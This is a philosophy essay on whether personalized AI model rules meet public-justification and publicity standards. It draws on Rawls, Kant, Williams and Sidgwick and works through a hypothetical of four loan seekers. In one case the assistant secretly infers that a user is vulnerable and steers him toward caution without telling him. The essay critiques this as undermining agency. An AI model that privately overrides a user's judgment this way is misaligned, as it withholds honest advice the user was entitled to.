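# The Publicity Condition and the Public Justification of Personalized AI Behavior Rules

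## Public justification and why one AI system follows different rules for different people

Public justification is an idea in political philosophy about when it is legitimate to impose a rule on people who disagree about religion, morality and how to live. A rule is publicly justified when each person subject to it has sufficient reason to endorse it. A related idea, the publicity condition in the American philosopher John Rawls's (1921–2002) theory of justice, requires that people know the principles governing their society and publicly recognize that everyone accepts them.

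Philosophers developed the publicity condition and the idea of public justification for constitutions and laws. AI assistants are a new setting for both ideas, because one assistant can follow different rules for different people, and some of the people affected never learn what the rules are. Few writers have applied the publicity condition to rules that vary by user, so much of what follows extends political theory to a case those philosophers did not have in mind.

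### Rawls and reasonable disagreement

The social contract theorists Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau and Kant tied the legitimacy of political power to the consent of the people living under it. By Kant's time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, the standard had shifted from what people actually agree to toward what they have reason to agree to. The tradition then received little attention for more than a century. Rawls became the leading figure in its revival with *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which he asks readers to imagine people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their own wealth, talents or religion, so they can't tailor the principles to their own advantage.

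In what Rawls called a well-ordered society, everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that everyone else accepts them. The main institutions satisfy those principles, and citizens have good grounds to believe that they do. Citizens also have a strong enough sense of justice that they generally comply. This is an ideal for judging real societies. Knowledge is part of its definition, so a society with just institutions would not qualify if its members didn't know what principles those institutions followed.

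Rawls later saw a difficulty in his own account. People who reason freely and in good faith still disagree about fundamental values, a fact he called reasonable pluralism. They disagree because the evidence on moral questions is complicated, they weigh it differently, and they have had different experiences. A free society will therefore never unite around one religion or one complete moral philosophy, including the one he used to defend his principles in 1971. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he tried to show how citizens who disagree in this way could still live under terms that each of them has reason to accept.

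### The public justification principle

Many theories address that problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts them using a formula called the public justification principle. A coercive law *L* is publicly justified for the members of the public, *P*, if and only if each member *i* has a sufficient reason, *Rᵢ*, to endorse it.

The word "every" makes the principle demanding, because a large majority with good reasons does not outweigh one member who has none. "Sufficient" means that something counts in favor of endorsing the law and nothing defeats it. Suppose everyone cares about justice for the poor, and a new welfare program serves that end. This shared concern is a reason to endorse the program, but not a sufficient one if another program would reduce poverty more effectively.

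The subscript *i* in *Rᵢ* marks the main split in the field. On the consensus view, public justification must rest on reasons that all citizens share, or at least can assess by shared standards. A speed limit is an easy case because everyone can see that it prevents deaths. The convergence view lets the reasons differ from person to person. In the standard example, one person has apples and wants bananas, another has bananas and wants apples, and each has a different reason to endorse the trade. Convergence theorists, of whom the American philosopher Gerald Gaus was the most prominent, commonly require that a reason be intelligible, meaning that other people can see it as a good reason for the person who holds it, by that person's own standards. This test can admit a believer's religious reason even when the audience is an atheist, but it excludes a mere outburst.

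Most theorists still favor consensus, though Rawls seems to have used both consensus and convergence. He wanted citizens to work out a political conception of justice in shared terms, and then left each of them to fit it with their own faith or philosophy.

Both camps need a way to decide what reasons a person has, because people misread documents, believe false reports and refuse things out of spite. They use idealization, which attributes to people the reasons they would recognize with better information and reasoning. If a borrower supports a lending rule only because she misread the interest rate, her support does not give her sufficient reason to endorse it. Theorists disagree about how much to idealize. Assuming perfect rationality and complete information removes a great deal of error, but may produce reasons that the actual person would not recognize. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff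 objected that people may have no reason to care what their idealized counterparts would recommend. Gaus and Kevin Vallier, another convergence theorist, adopted moderate idealization, which assumes adequate information and reasoning and stays closer to the actual person's own reasons.

Theorists also disagree about the scale at which public justification applies. Rawls applied the test to constitutional essentials and basic questions of justice, while the political philosopher Jonathan Quong applies it first to individual laws. The same question arises for an AI company's rules. One could ask whether everyone has reason to accept the whole arrangement under which an assistant treats people differently, or whether everyone has reason to accept each different treatment, and the two tests could give different results.

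### The layers that fix an assistant's behavior

What an assistant does in a particular conversation depends on several layers of training and instruction, and different parties control them.

The developer controls the deepest layer. It trains the model and steers the training with a specification, a document stating how the system should behave. OpenAI's specification is the Model Spec. The company calls it "our public description of how we want our models to behave" in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the announcement of the October 2026 revision. Anthropic's specification for the Claude models is *Claude’s Constitution*, which shapes training directly and is the company's final authority on how it wants Claude to be.

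In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as a text about character and virtue. "Rule" here therefore means any settled pattern in how an assistant treats people, whether the developer wrote it down as an instruction or produced it by training a disposition. An assistant's behavior can also differ from the written text. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

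The Spec allows the assistant to behave differently with different people. OpenAI ranks instructions in what it calls a chain of command, which Mowshowitz found fundamentally unchanged in the October revision. Root-level rules are at the top. Only the Spec can set them, and neither businesses nor users can switch them off. Below them are principles that a user can override by asking explicitly, followed by guidelines, which are weak defaults that even an implicit signal can override. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) that most of the rules are defaults of some kind. Anyone who has read the Spec therefore knows that the assistant may treat other people differently, but not how it treats any particular one of them.

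The next layer belongs to the operator, a business or developer that deploys the AI system in its own product and gives it standing instructions. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* lists operators among Claude's three "principals", the parties it serves, alongside Anthropic and end users. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes much the same division for OpenAI's model, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

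An operator usually gives its instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message and the user usually doesn't see. AI companies also write system prompts for their own chat apps, but only some publish them. The operator's freedom is limited, including in areas close to lending. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) clarifies the company's requirements for high-risk uses in fields such as health and finance.

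Users add their own layer of customization, some of it cosmetic. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described a menu where people could choose ChatGPT's base style and tone and adjust its warmth and emoji use. Stored memory affects more than style because it carries facts and wishes from one conversation into the next. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), by the founder of a German site for IT professionals, describes the October Spec's new section on memory. Under that section, the model should not turn a one-off request into a standing preference unless the user says so, or carry private facts into the wrong setting. If a woman has told the assistant that she is pregnant, the message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal it.

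The system's inferences about a user form a further layer. The Spec requires the model to distinguish what a user said from what it has inferred, and Cornelißen reports that an inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction at the same level or a higher one. When matters are unclear or sensitive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. Similarly, a user can request an answer slanted toward a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that request from what it thinks the user would like to hear.

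Finally, people who believe they are using the same assistant may be using different models. On 29 October 2026, the day the new Spec came out, OpenAI also changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make its replies more concise and less flattering. According to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) on Releasebot, a site that collects such notices, the change applied to people on the Free and Go plans and people who had not signed in, but not to the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers. How much the assistant flattered someone therefore depended partly on that person's plan. OpenAI also has versions for particular fields. It offers healthcare configurations to developers and a life-sciences model to approved research customers, and its *Changelog* (2026) describes two tiers of access for approved cybersecurity defenders.

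### Four people ask about a loan

These layers are easier to compare in a hypothetical case. Four people with similar incomes ask the same assistant whether they should take out similar loans to replace their cars.

Ana uses the assistant with its ordinary settings and gets the default answer. The assistant works out the loan's total cost, asks what she could afford if her hours were cut, and mentions cheaper ways to borrow. The developer set the rule behind this answer.

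Ben consults an AI assistant through his bank's app. The bank has instructed the assistant to favor the bank's own products and to keep that instruction confidential. Ben gets accurate figures and a friendly recommendation to borrow from the bank. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the October revision, cites commitments about the company's intention to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue. Such commitments concern the developer's motives, but the commercial interest in Ben's conversation is the bank's.

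Chloe belongs to a religion that forbids paying interest, and she has asked the assistant to respect the ban in all its financial advice. It advises her against the loan and describes interest-free arrangements, some of which would cost her more than Ana's cheapest option. Her rule differs from Ana's at least as much as Ben's does, but Chloe chose it and can withdraw it.

Dev has told the assistant nothing about himself. It infers that he is vulnerable from the hour at which he writes and the way he describes his debts. It gives him more cautious advice than it gives Ana, dwells on what happens to people who fall behind, and suggests that he wait a month. It does not tell him why, and he assumes that everyone gets the same answer.

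Dev's rule may well be kind, and it may even save him from a bad loan, but it is hard to reconcile with the October Spec, at least if the model makes the judgment itself. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. Such a model uncomfortably resembles the theorist who idealizes. Both attribute to a person reasons he has not voiced, on the ground that he would recognize them if he saw his situation more clearly. But the theorist is asking whether a rule is legitimate, while the assistant acts on its guess during Dev's conversation and gives him no chance to correct it.

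The public justification principle does not, as it stands, settle whether Ben and Dev need to be told, because a person can have a sufficient reason that nobody has ever presented to him. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states explicitly that one member's reason for endorsing a law need not be common knowledge, meaning something everyone knows and knows the others know. Common knowledge would be an additional condition that the principle does not impose.

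This concession covers people's *reasons*, but whether the *rule* itself may stay hidden is a separate question. It seldom comes up with ordinary legislation, because legislatures normally publish their laws. Philosophers who agree on the principle could still disagree on this question. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that norms can be justified only through real discussion among the people concerned, and Ben cannot discuss an instruction he has never heard of. Gaus requires no such discussion, as long as each person has sufficient reason to accept the rule.

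The cases of Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev therefore raise the question of which of the four rules could be justified to everyone subject to them, and of whether a rule can be justified in this way if the people subject to it do not know it exists.

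## What the publicity condition requires

Rawls would have rejected a secret set of principles for a society even if every member had excellent reasons to endorse it. Exactly what he wanted people to know is harder to determine, because he stated the publicity condition several times between 1971 and 1993 and made it stronger.

### A public system of rules

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls defines an institution as a public system of rules that creates offices, rights, duties and penalties. Parliaments, markets and games all fit the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) quotes his explanation that rules are public when everyone who takes part knows what he would know if the rules, and his own part in them, had come from an agreement. He also knows that the others know this, and "that they know ...".

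Nobody needs to have actually made such an agreement. Rawls uses it to measure how much a person ought to know, since people who agree to terms normally know the terms and know that the other side knows them too. By that measure Ben knows too little, because if the bank had asked him to agree to an assistant that favors the bank's loans without saying so, he would have learned of the instruction from the request.

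The phrase "and so on" makes the requirement stronger than it looks. Let *p* be the statement that a particular rule is in force, and let *E*(*p*) mean that everyone knows *p*. People have general knowledge of the rule if *E*(*p*) is true, and mutual knowledge if *E*(*E*(*p*)) is also true, meaning that everyone knows that everyone knows *p*. Common knowledge requires every statement in the infinite series *E*(*p*), *E*(*E*(*p*)), *E*(*E*(*E*(*p*))), and so on.

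Suppose the bank emailed each customer separately to disclose its instruction, and every customer read the email. All of them would know about the instruction, but Ben could not tell whether anyone else had received the message. If the bank instead put a notice across the app's opening screen, each customer would see it and realize that the others could hardly miss it. Because the announcement is open, people can reason about what others know as far as they need to, without thinking an infinite series of thoughts. Rawls admitted that real institutions do not always meet this standard, and he treated it as a simplifying assumption.

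In a well-ordered society, people also know that "the others accept the same principles of justice", according to the definition reprinted in *A Theory of Justice Excerpts* (2015). Ben could know about the bank's rule, and know that all the other customers knew about it, without knowing whether they thought it fair.

Publicity also limits which principles people behind the veil of ignorance may choose. Rawls separately requires those principles to be universal, so that everyone can understand and follow them, but people can all follow a principle without knowing that others do. In a drought, for example, every household in a town might quietly save water while believing that it is the only one doing so. The people choosing principles must therefore also consider how each one would work once everyone openly recognized it as part of their society's charter.

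Rawls separates the rules of an institution from the strategies people use to get the most out of them, so a parliament's procedures have to be public but a party's plan for exploiting them does not. He also lets people within one part of an institution make rules that only they know, provided the rules serve generally accepted ends and do not harm anyone else. A bank might appeal to either allowance. It could call its instruction a sales strategy, like a supermarket's decision to put expensive cereal at eye level. That fairly describes the bank's motive, but Ben thinks the assistant is answering his question, and the instruction determines the answer he gets. The allowance for internal rules helps the bank less, since Ben is an outsider and may end up with a worse loan.

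### The three levels of full publicity

Rawls divided publicity into three levels in his 1980 lectures and again in *Political Liberalism*. The first covers the principles of justice and whether the main institutions satisfy them. *A Theory of Justice* had already described a well-ordered society whose citizens know both.

The second level concerns the general beliefs that support the principles, such as beliefs about human psychology or how markets and courts tend to work. Citizens must broadly share these beliefs and be able to defend them by methods they all accept. *Rawls on Freedom and Equality* (2013), a commentary on the 1980 lecture on this subject, identifies those methods with common sense and the methods and settled findings of science. Agreeing on principles therefore also means agreeing on how to weigh evidence. Rawls excludes controversial doctrines from this level without deciding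 whether they are true.

The third level is the full justification of the principles, including the ideas about persons and social cooperation it depends on. Citizens must know this justification or at least be able to find it in their public culture, though Rawls did not expect most of them to study it. A society that meets all three levels satisfies what he called the full publicity condition.

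Samuel Freeman argues in *The burdens of public justification* that Rawls's concern for publicity explains much of how his theory changed after *A Theory of Justice*. This fits the difficulty Rawls found in that book. If the full justification of a society's principles rests on one moral philosophy, citizens who reject that philosophy can read the justification but cannot use it to justify anything to one another.

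A rule can meet one level of publicity without meeting the others, as Dev's case shows. Suppose everyone knows, because the developer has announced it, that its assistant gives more cautious financial advice to people who seem vulnerable. The rule still depends on a general belief, perhaps that people who write about their debts late at night are more likely to fall behind on a loan. Dev can look up the evidence if published research supports that belief. But if the belief comes from a pattern in the company's own records that no outsider has examined, he can't tell whether the treatment has any basis, even though he knows how the assistant treats him. Full publicity would also require the company to make its complete argument available, including its reasons for thinking that protecting Dev justifies treating him differently from Ana.

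Rawls proposed full publicity for political justice because a society's basic institutions shape its members' characters and aims. He allowed that it might be less compelling for other moral ideas. Applying his levels to the loan case shows what they would require, but the company may not be obliged to meet them, because its assistant might not be enough like a basic institution.

### Restrictions on reasons and restrictions on rules

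Rawls's better-known doctrine of public reason restricts the reasons that people may use to justify political power, whereas what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the doctrine of public rules restricts the rules themselves. Under the doctrine of public reason, a Christian who opposes abortion may follow her religious reasons in her own life, but if she wants the law to forbid abortion, she should argue from reasons that all reasonable citizens share. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) applies the doctrine to judges, officials and candidates for office when they discuss fundamental political questions, but not to discussion in churches, universities and clubs.

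A rule can satisfy either doctrine while violating the other. Chloe's religion forbids paying interest. A government that shared her faith could forbid it for everyone, cite scripture as the reason and publicize the ban widely. Citizens would know the rule, but its justification would violate public reason. Dev's rule has the opposite problem. Nearly everyone can accept preventing ruinous debt as a reason for it, but Dev doesn't know the rule exists.

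### Williams's tests for a public rule

The political philosopher Andrew Williams developed the doctrine of public rules in 1998, in a dispute with the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen believed that justice applies to personal choices as well as to laws. He thought concern for the worst off should guide people's choice of job, although they may also give some weight to their own interests and need not take on especially burdensome work.

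Williams objected that nobody could tell whether people were living up to Cohen's principle. To judge a surgeon who gives up medicine to paint, for example, other people would have to know which of the jobs open to her would do most for the worst off, how burdensome she finds surgery, and how much self-interest the principle permits. She might not know all of this herself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws several tests from Rawls and Williams. A public rule must not be self-effacing, which means that it must not work only if some people don't know it, or don't know that others know it. It must be determinate, or clear enough that people know what to do. It must also be accessible, which means that people can get the facts they need to apply it. Rawls used this test against principles that distribute welfare. Nobody can measure welfare accurately across a population, so he preferred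 principles about things like income and rights.

Finally, other people must be able to verify compliance. This requirement is most plausible when it concerns whether people in general comply. Nobody knows whether a particular neighbor drops litter when he is alone, but anyone who walks through the park can get a fair idea of whether people follow the rule against littering.

These tests need some adjustment to apply to an assistant. Williams was writing about duties that citizens have to carry out, but in the loan case the assistant carries out the rule and the result affects the user. Accessibility therefore means that users can find out the facts that determine their treatment, and verification means that people outside the company can tell how well the assistant follows its rules.

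On this reading, the bank's instruction to Ben's assistant, "Favor our own products", is determinate because it leaves little room for doubt. But it is also self-effacing. It works best on customers who think the recommendation is impartial, so publishing it would make it less effective.

Dev's rule could survive publication better, since a warning about missed payments may be just as useful to someone who knows why he is getting it. But it does badly on the other tests, because "vulnerable" is vague and Dev cannot find out what the system has inferred about him. Even if the company published the rule in full, he could not tell whether it applied to him.

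Chloe can check the assistant's answers more easily because she made the request, knows when it applies, and can see whether an answer recommends a loan with interest. Outsiders cannot read her conversations, but they could still test whether the assistant generally honors requests like hers. Ana can check the advice she gets in much the same way if the developer publishes its default rule.

Cohen thought such tests were too strict a requirement on justice. One of his examples is a norm that women should not have to do more housework than men for no good reason. A husband refuses to wash the dishes because his back hurts. To judge him fairly, one would need to know how bad the pain is and how his other chores compare with his wife's. Nobody can determine these things precisely, yet it would be odd to abandon the norm for that reason. Cohen concluded that justice can require people to make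 a good-faith effort even when no public standard specifies how much is enough.

Supporters of public rules can reply that precision matters most when a rule's burdens are large compared with its benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this reply as incomplete because it does not cover cases where burdens and benefits are about equal. It is still a sensible way to rank which of an assistant's rules most need to be precise. Precision matters more in a rule about whom to steer away from a loan, where vagueness can leave someone without a car, than in a rule about when to use emoji, where vagueness does little harm.

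### Kant's hypothetical test

A weaker standard requires only that a rule could survive being made known. Kant proposed one in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), writing that actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the policy behind an action. The action and the person's motives may remain secret as long as the policy could be announced. Kant meant the test to be purely negative, so passing it does not show that a maxim is right.

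In one of Kant's examples, a large state wants to absorb a smaller one that divides its territory. The large state cannot announce this policy, because other small states would unite against it or rival powers would compete for the smaller state. Kant takes the need for concealment as a sign that the policy is illegitimate. The bank's policy toward Ben looks similar, because if he knew about it, he would discount the recommendation and shop around.

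However, publicity defeats a policy only if somebody has the power to resist it. Kant says that a ruler with irresistible power can openly threaten rebels with death, since the announcement does not frustrate his purpose. It seems to follow that the more powerful a despot becomes, the more of his policies pass the test. Likewise, if Ben's bank were the only one that would lend to him, it could disclose its instruction and lose very little business, so the policy would pass.

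Innocent plans can also fail when made public. If police announce the date of a raid on a local mafia, the gangsters will hide, but that does not make the raid unjust. The legal philosopher David Luban suggests that frustration should count against a policy only if the reaction that causes it rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds, a revision the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds sound. The gangsters hide to escape arrest, whereas Ben would look elsewhere for advice that serves his interests, which is a justifiable ground. Luban's version therefore gives the right result in both cases, but it relies on a prior judgment about whose reactions are justified.

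The result also depends on how generally one describes the policy, and Kant gives no rule for choosing a description. This problem has no similar fix. "Raid the warehouse on Tuesday" fails, while "the police may keep the dates of raids secret" passes. The bank can likewise choose between descriptions of what happened to Ben. "Recommend our car loan even when a cheaper one is available, and conceal this instruction" would probably fail, but "a business may promote its own products in its own app" would surprise nobody.

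Sometimes the more general description is respectable. US government agencies may refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists (a "Glomar response"), because even the reason for refusing could reveal what the document contains. The agency cannot explain the individual refusal, but the public can still debate the principle that allows such refusals and the checks on its use. A general principle like this is easier to defend when it includes an open acknowledgment that something will remain hidden, which the bank's bland sentence about promoting its own products omits.

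Whatever description one chooses, Kant's test does not require that anyone be told the rule. It depends on how an ideal, rational public would respond, so Dev's rule might well pass even if Dev never learns of it. Rawls's condition is also hypothetical in one respect, because the people behind the veil only imagine their principles in force. But they imagine a society whose members actually know the principles, so a rule that could be announced but never is would not give them what they chose. Luban connects the two standards on practical grounds, arguing that officials are more likely to make policies that could withstand publicity if they expect those policies to be made public.

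### Publishing a rule and opening the files

Rawls's publicity condition requires more than promulgation, the official publication of a law. Once a law is promulgated, a court can hold people to it even if they have never read it, because they could have looked it up. Rawls's condition requires people to actually know the rules and to know that others know them too. OpenAI has in effect promulgated its Model Spec, since anyone can read it, but presumably many ChatGPT users haven't, and even more couldn't say whether other users have. A legislature can also publish a law without giving reasons for it, which would not meet the higher levels of full publicity.

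Transparency, in the sense of access to documents, also differs from publicity. Freedom-of-information laws let citizens request government records, with exceptions for things like privacy, trade secrets and national security. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these laws are little known in many countries, and citizens use them less than one might expect. A government can therefore open its files without most people learning more about the rules that govern them.

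An AI company can also keep its files closed and make its rules public. The delegates who drafted the American constitution in 1787 met behind closed doors. James Madison, a delegate, defended the secrecy by arguing that members who had committed themselves publicly would have felt bound to stand by their first opinions. Americans could read the resulting constitution even though they hadn't heard the arguments that produced it. An AI company could release an enormous archive of training data without telling Ben anything useful about his bank, while a single sentence on his screen could disclose the instruction.

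### Three things that can be public

A demand for publicity may concern the rule itself, the fact that everyone has sufficient reason to accept it, or each person's particular reasons. The trade of apples for bananas shows the difference. The two traders know the terms, and each can see that the other is willing, but neither has to know why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public justification, the trade would still have a kind of public justification even if each trader found the other's reasons quite alien or didn't know them at all.

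In a society that meets Rawls's full publicity condition, it is common knowledge what the principles of justice are and that everyone accepts them. The shared political argument for the principles is available to all. Citizens usually also have their own grounds for accepting them, often religious or philosophical. They know this about one another, but they need not know what those grounds are. Gaus defended a less demanding alternative, weak publicity.

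The table uses Dev's rule to compare Rawls's standard with the public justification principle alone. The comparison assumes that everyone has sufficient reason to accept the rule.

| What may be public | Example | Knowledge required for full publicity | Knowledge required by the public justification principle alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | The assistant gives more cautious advice to people who seem vulnerable | Common knowledge | Not settled by the principle |
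| The fact that the rule is justified to everyone | Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev each have sufficient reason to accept it | Common knowledge that everyone accepts the rule, with the shared justification known or at least available | None, although the fact must be true |
| Each person's reasons | Dev fears bankruptcy, while Chloe believes her faith requires protecting debtors | Shared political reasons known or at least available; private grounds may stay private | None, although each person must have a sufficient reason |

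## Arguments for public rules and for secret ones

Rawls's standard requires more than public justification alone, so it needs separate arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws three from Rawls and Andrew Williams, based on political autonomy, civic friendship and stability. Each is meant to show why people should know the rules, understand them and be able to see that others follow them. A utilitarian tradition opposed to all three holds that some acts are right only if nobody finds out about them.

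### Autonomy, friendship and stability

The argument from political autonomy assumes that each citizen has an important interest in freely identifying with the constraints she lives under, which means understanding and endorsing their justification. She can't do this if she doesn't know about a constraint or if it is too vague for her to tell what it requires. She also needs to be able to recognize the constraints as the result of other people complying with principles of justice. A hidden rule therefore sets back this interest even when it benefits her. Dev, for example, gets cautious advice without knowing that a policy is behind it, so he can't endorse the policy or object to it.

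Critics such as Joseph Raz and Steven Wall deny that the interest in political autonomy is so weighty. They were objecting to Rawls's doctrine of public reason, but the objection also applies here. Most people live under laws whose justification they have never studied, and many of them live well. So, the objection goes, we shouldn't give up a beneficial rule merely because the people it benefits can't know about it. A defender of publicity could answer that someone who has never read the tax code can still look it up and complain, but Dev can't look up the secret rule.

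Rawls compared citizens who maintain just institutions to an orchestra, whose players take pride in a performance that none of them could give alone. According to the argument from civic friendship, citizens have a weighty interest in sharing such an achievement, but can do so only if each has good grounds for believing that she and the others are doing their part. Citizens who can't tell whether others follow the rules miss some of this good, much as players would if they couldn't hear one another.

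The weak point is the assumption that citizens can't get this good in another way. Simon Caney and others have argued that democracies can achieve civic friendship without public reason. Perhaps democracies can also achieve it without fully public rules. Neighbors who clear a flooded street together may feel strong fellowship without knowing the principles behind the town's drainage budget.

The argument from stability is purely practical. Just institutions are worth preserving, and people are more likely to support institutions they believe to be just. They are more likely to believe this if the rules are clear and they can see other people complying. But this assumes that what they see will reassure them. If a tax authority published accurate figures showing widespread evasion, honest taxpayers might stop paying too.

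### Cohen's appeal to good faith

Besides the husband with the bad back, Cohen gave a second example of justice without a precise public standard. In Britain during the Second World War, people expected everyone, as a matter of justice, to "do his bit". Nobody could have said exactly how much sacrifice this required, and some people couldn't tell whether they were giving enough. Cohen would sooner have given up the demand for public standards than the wartime norm, because he cared about a reasonably effective effort, made in good faith, across the whole society.

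Both examples fit the reply that precision matters most when a rule's burdens are large compared with its benefits. Washing dishes is a small burden for the husband, and although the war effort burdened people far more, its benefit was enormous.

The more a rule requires people to sacrifice, the less fair its vagueness is to conscientious people, who may give more than justice requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who takes a grueling job for the sake of the worst off because she doesn't realize she was entitled to choose a more pleasant one. People who make large sacrifices also have a stronger claim to know that others are making theirs, because otherwise they may be making up for people who shirk. These worries fit the earlier arguments quite well, since the woman misunderstands the constraint she lives under, and people who can't tell whether others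 are shirking lack the assurance that civic friendship requires.

The norms in Cohen's examples are vague but publicly known. Everyone in wartime Britain knew they were supposed to do their bit. His objection therefore weakens the demand that rules be precise and easy to check, but not the demand that people know about them. A developer could cite Cohen to defend the vague word "vulnerable" in Dev's rule, but not to defend keeping the rule from Dev.

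### Sidgwick on secret morality

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who judged acts by how much happiness they produce overall, defended concealment. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he compared lying with celibacy. It would be disastrous if everyone lied freely or if everyone stayed celibate. Society can openly accept celibacy because most people's desire to marry will keep it rare. But if society openly accepted lying whenever it was useful, the dislike of lying that keeps it rare would fade. An occasional lie may therefore do good only as long as people keep believing that lying is wrong.

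Sidgwick concluded that an act can be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly, and that it can be right to teach one group of people what it would be wrong to teach another. People with little time or training might apply a complicated rule too broadly, or stop trusting a principle with so many exceptions. He thought this doctrine should itself "be kept comparatively secret". Philosophers call such a view esoteric morality.

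The utilitarians Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick with a series of examples in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), the Polish version of a paper first published in English. Suppose people ought to give all their spare money to the very poor. If philosophers said so publicly, most people might ignore them, or even give up on ethics altogether. A public standard of 10 percent of income might raise more. A philosopher who believed this should recommend 10 percent in public, give more herself, and privately tell an unusually generous friend to give more too.

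This is a mild form of secrecy. In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, Singer says he would explain the reasoning to anyone who thought the matter through and asked why the figure was only 10 percent. He adds that he has not endorsed that figure in recent years and has published a scale of giving that rises to a third of income for the highest earners.

Another of their examples depends on much stricter secrecy. A soldier with two small children admits to desertion, for which the penalty is life in prison. Only one or two trusted people know what he did. The general gives him duties away from the front, orders him to stay silent and has the records destroyed. The children keep their father, and because nobody else hears of it, the army's discipline doesn't suffer. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think the general may have acted rightly, but that showing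 the same mercy in public would have been wrong.

They accept an even harder case, in which a surgeon secretly kills one patient to save four others with the organs. They say a utilitarian must call this right if secrecy is perfect and success is certain. They add that real doctors never have such guarantees, and that it is probably best to tell doctors, even in private, never to consider such a killing.

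The deserter's case is more troubling because it could easily happen. Suppose a second father deserts in full view of his regiment and goes to prison for life. The general can't tell him why the other man went free without destroying the secrecy that made the mercy right. Michael Cholbi (2020) makes this kind of objection in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, arguing that esoteric theories fail to justify the benefits and burdens they assign because knowledge of benefits and burdens is strongly first-personal.

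De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that the general can't justify himself to others, but reply that whether he needs to is itself a moral question, which nobody can settle by defining morality as a public code. This is a fair answer to an argument from definition, but it doesn't give the second soldier any reason to accept his sentence.

Brad Hooker also judges morality largely by its consequences, but he applies that test to general rules instead of single acts. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), he holds that moral rules must be suitable for teaching and for justifying one's behavior to other people. He points out that if each act is judged only by its results, a person could do the right thing while others would be right to blame and punish him for it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer had already found a gap in Hooker's position. Hooker allows people to break ordinary rules to prevent a disaster,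 and sometimes only a lie will prevent one.

### Rule by an enlightened few

The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism". The phrase evokes colonial officials who teach simple rules to the people they govern and quietly exempt themselves. Singer replies in the interview with Walker that the colonial attitude is objectionable but that esoteric morality doesn't depend on it. He is right that someone can keep a secret for good reasons without believing that one nation is superior to another. But someone must still decide who can be trusted with the truth, and the people who aren't told can't correct that person's mistakes.

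Walker asked Singer for a historical example of a well-meant public deception that had worked, and Singer couldn't think of one on the spot. This is weak evidence against such deceptions because, as Walker observed, successful ones tend to stay hidden. But that also means anyone who claims they usually do good has few examples to cite.

Sidgwick believed that secrecy would be unnecessary in a community made up entirely of enlightened utilitarians. Adrian Piper argued in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation* (1978) that even this community would need it. She relied on a puzzle about promises from the legal philosopher D. H. Hodgson. If everyone is known to decide each act by its consequences, my promise to play tennis with you gives me an extra reason to turn up only if it makes you expect me more. But you should expect me more only if the promise gives me that extra reason. Because the reason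 and the expectation depend on each other, the promise alone can't create either.

Allan Gibbard and David Lewis replied that a shared history of keeping agreements would supply the missing expectation. Piper answered that this assumes the practice they need to show is possible. Her answer has some force for an imaginary society that starts without a practice of promising, but real societies already have one.

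Piper's argument about manipulation is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on the puzzle. If a friend who you know always acts to maximize the general happiness advises you to take a job, you can't tell whether he wants you to take it, or has worked out that you tend to resist advice and hopes you will turn it down. Piper borrows a distinction between calculation, which adjusts one's own responses to serve a goal, and manipulation, which bypasses another person's reason. A therapist can calculate without manipulating because she can appeal to the patient's own judgment, which a utilitarian who has to hide his aims can't do.

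Parents also arrange what their children see and hear, but they can justify this on the grounds that the children may approve once they grow up. Piper's utilitarian can't expect such approval later, and lives like "the only adult in a community of children". Dev's position is a little like a child's, except that he is already an adult.

### Eggleston's case against the condition

Even if secrecy is usually manipulative, an acceptable moral theory might not have to be public. In *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, Ben Eggleston (2013) distinguishes three versions of the publicity requirement. The mildest rules out only theories that could require everyone to stop accepting them. A stricter version rules out theories that could require even one person not to accept them. Rawls's version, the strictest, also requires people to publicly acknowledge the theory to one another. Eggleston rejects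 all three, arguing mainly against the mildest.

He argues first that the requirement begs the question. Teaching a moral theory is an act with consequences, like any other. Critics exempt this kind of act from judgment by its consequences when they insist that the right theory must always permit people to believe it, and utilitarians deny that any act is exempt.

Eggleston also argues that the requirement is far too demanding. Suppose someone can prevent a catastrophe only by doing something that will cause everyone to abandon the correct moral theory. Any theory with even a modest duty to prevent catastrophes requires her to do it, and so fails the requirement. Kant's theory also fails if the only alternative to such an act is a lie that the theory forbids. To pass, a theory would have to put people's continued acceptance of it above human life and everything else, which no sensible theory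 does.

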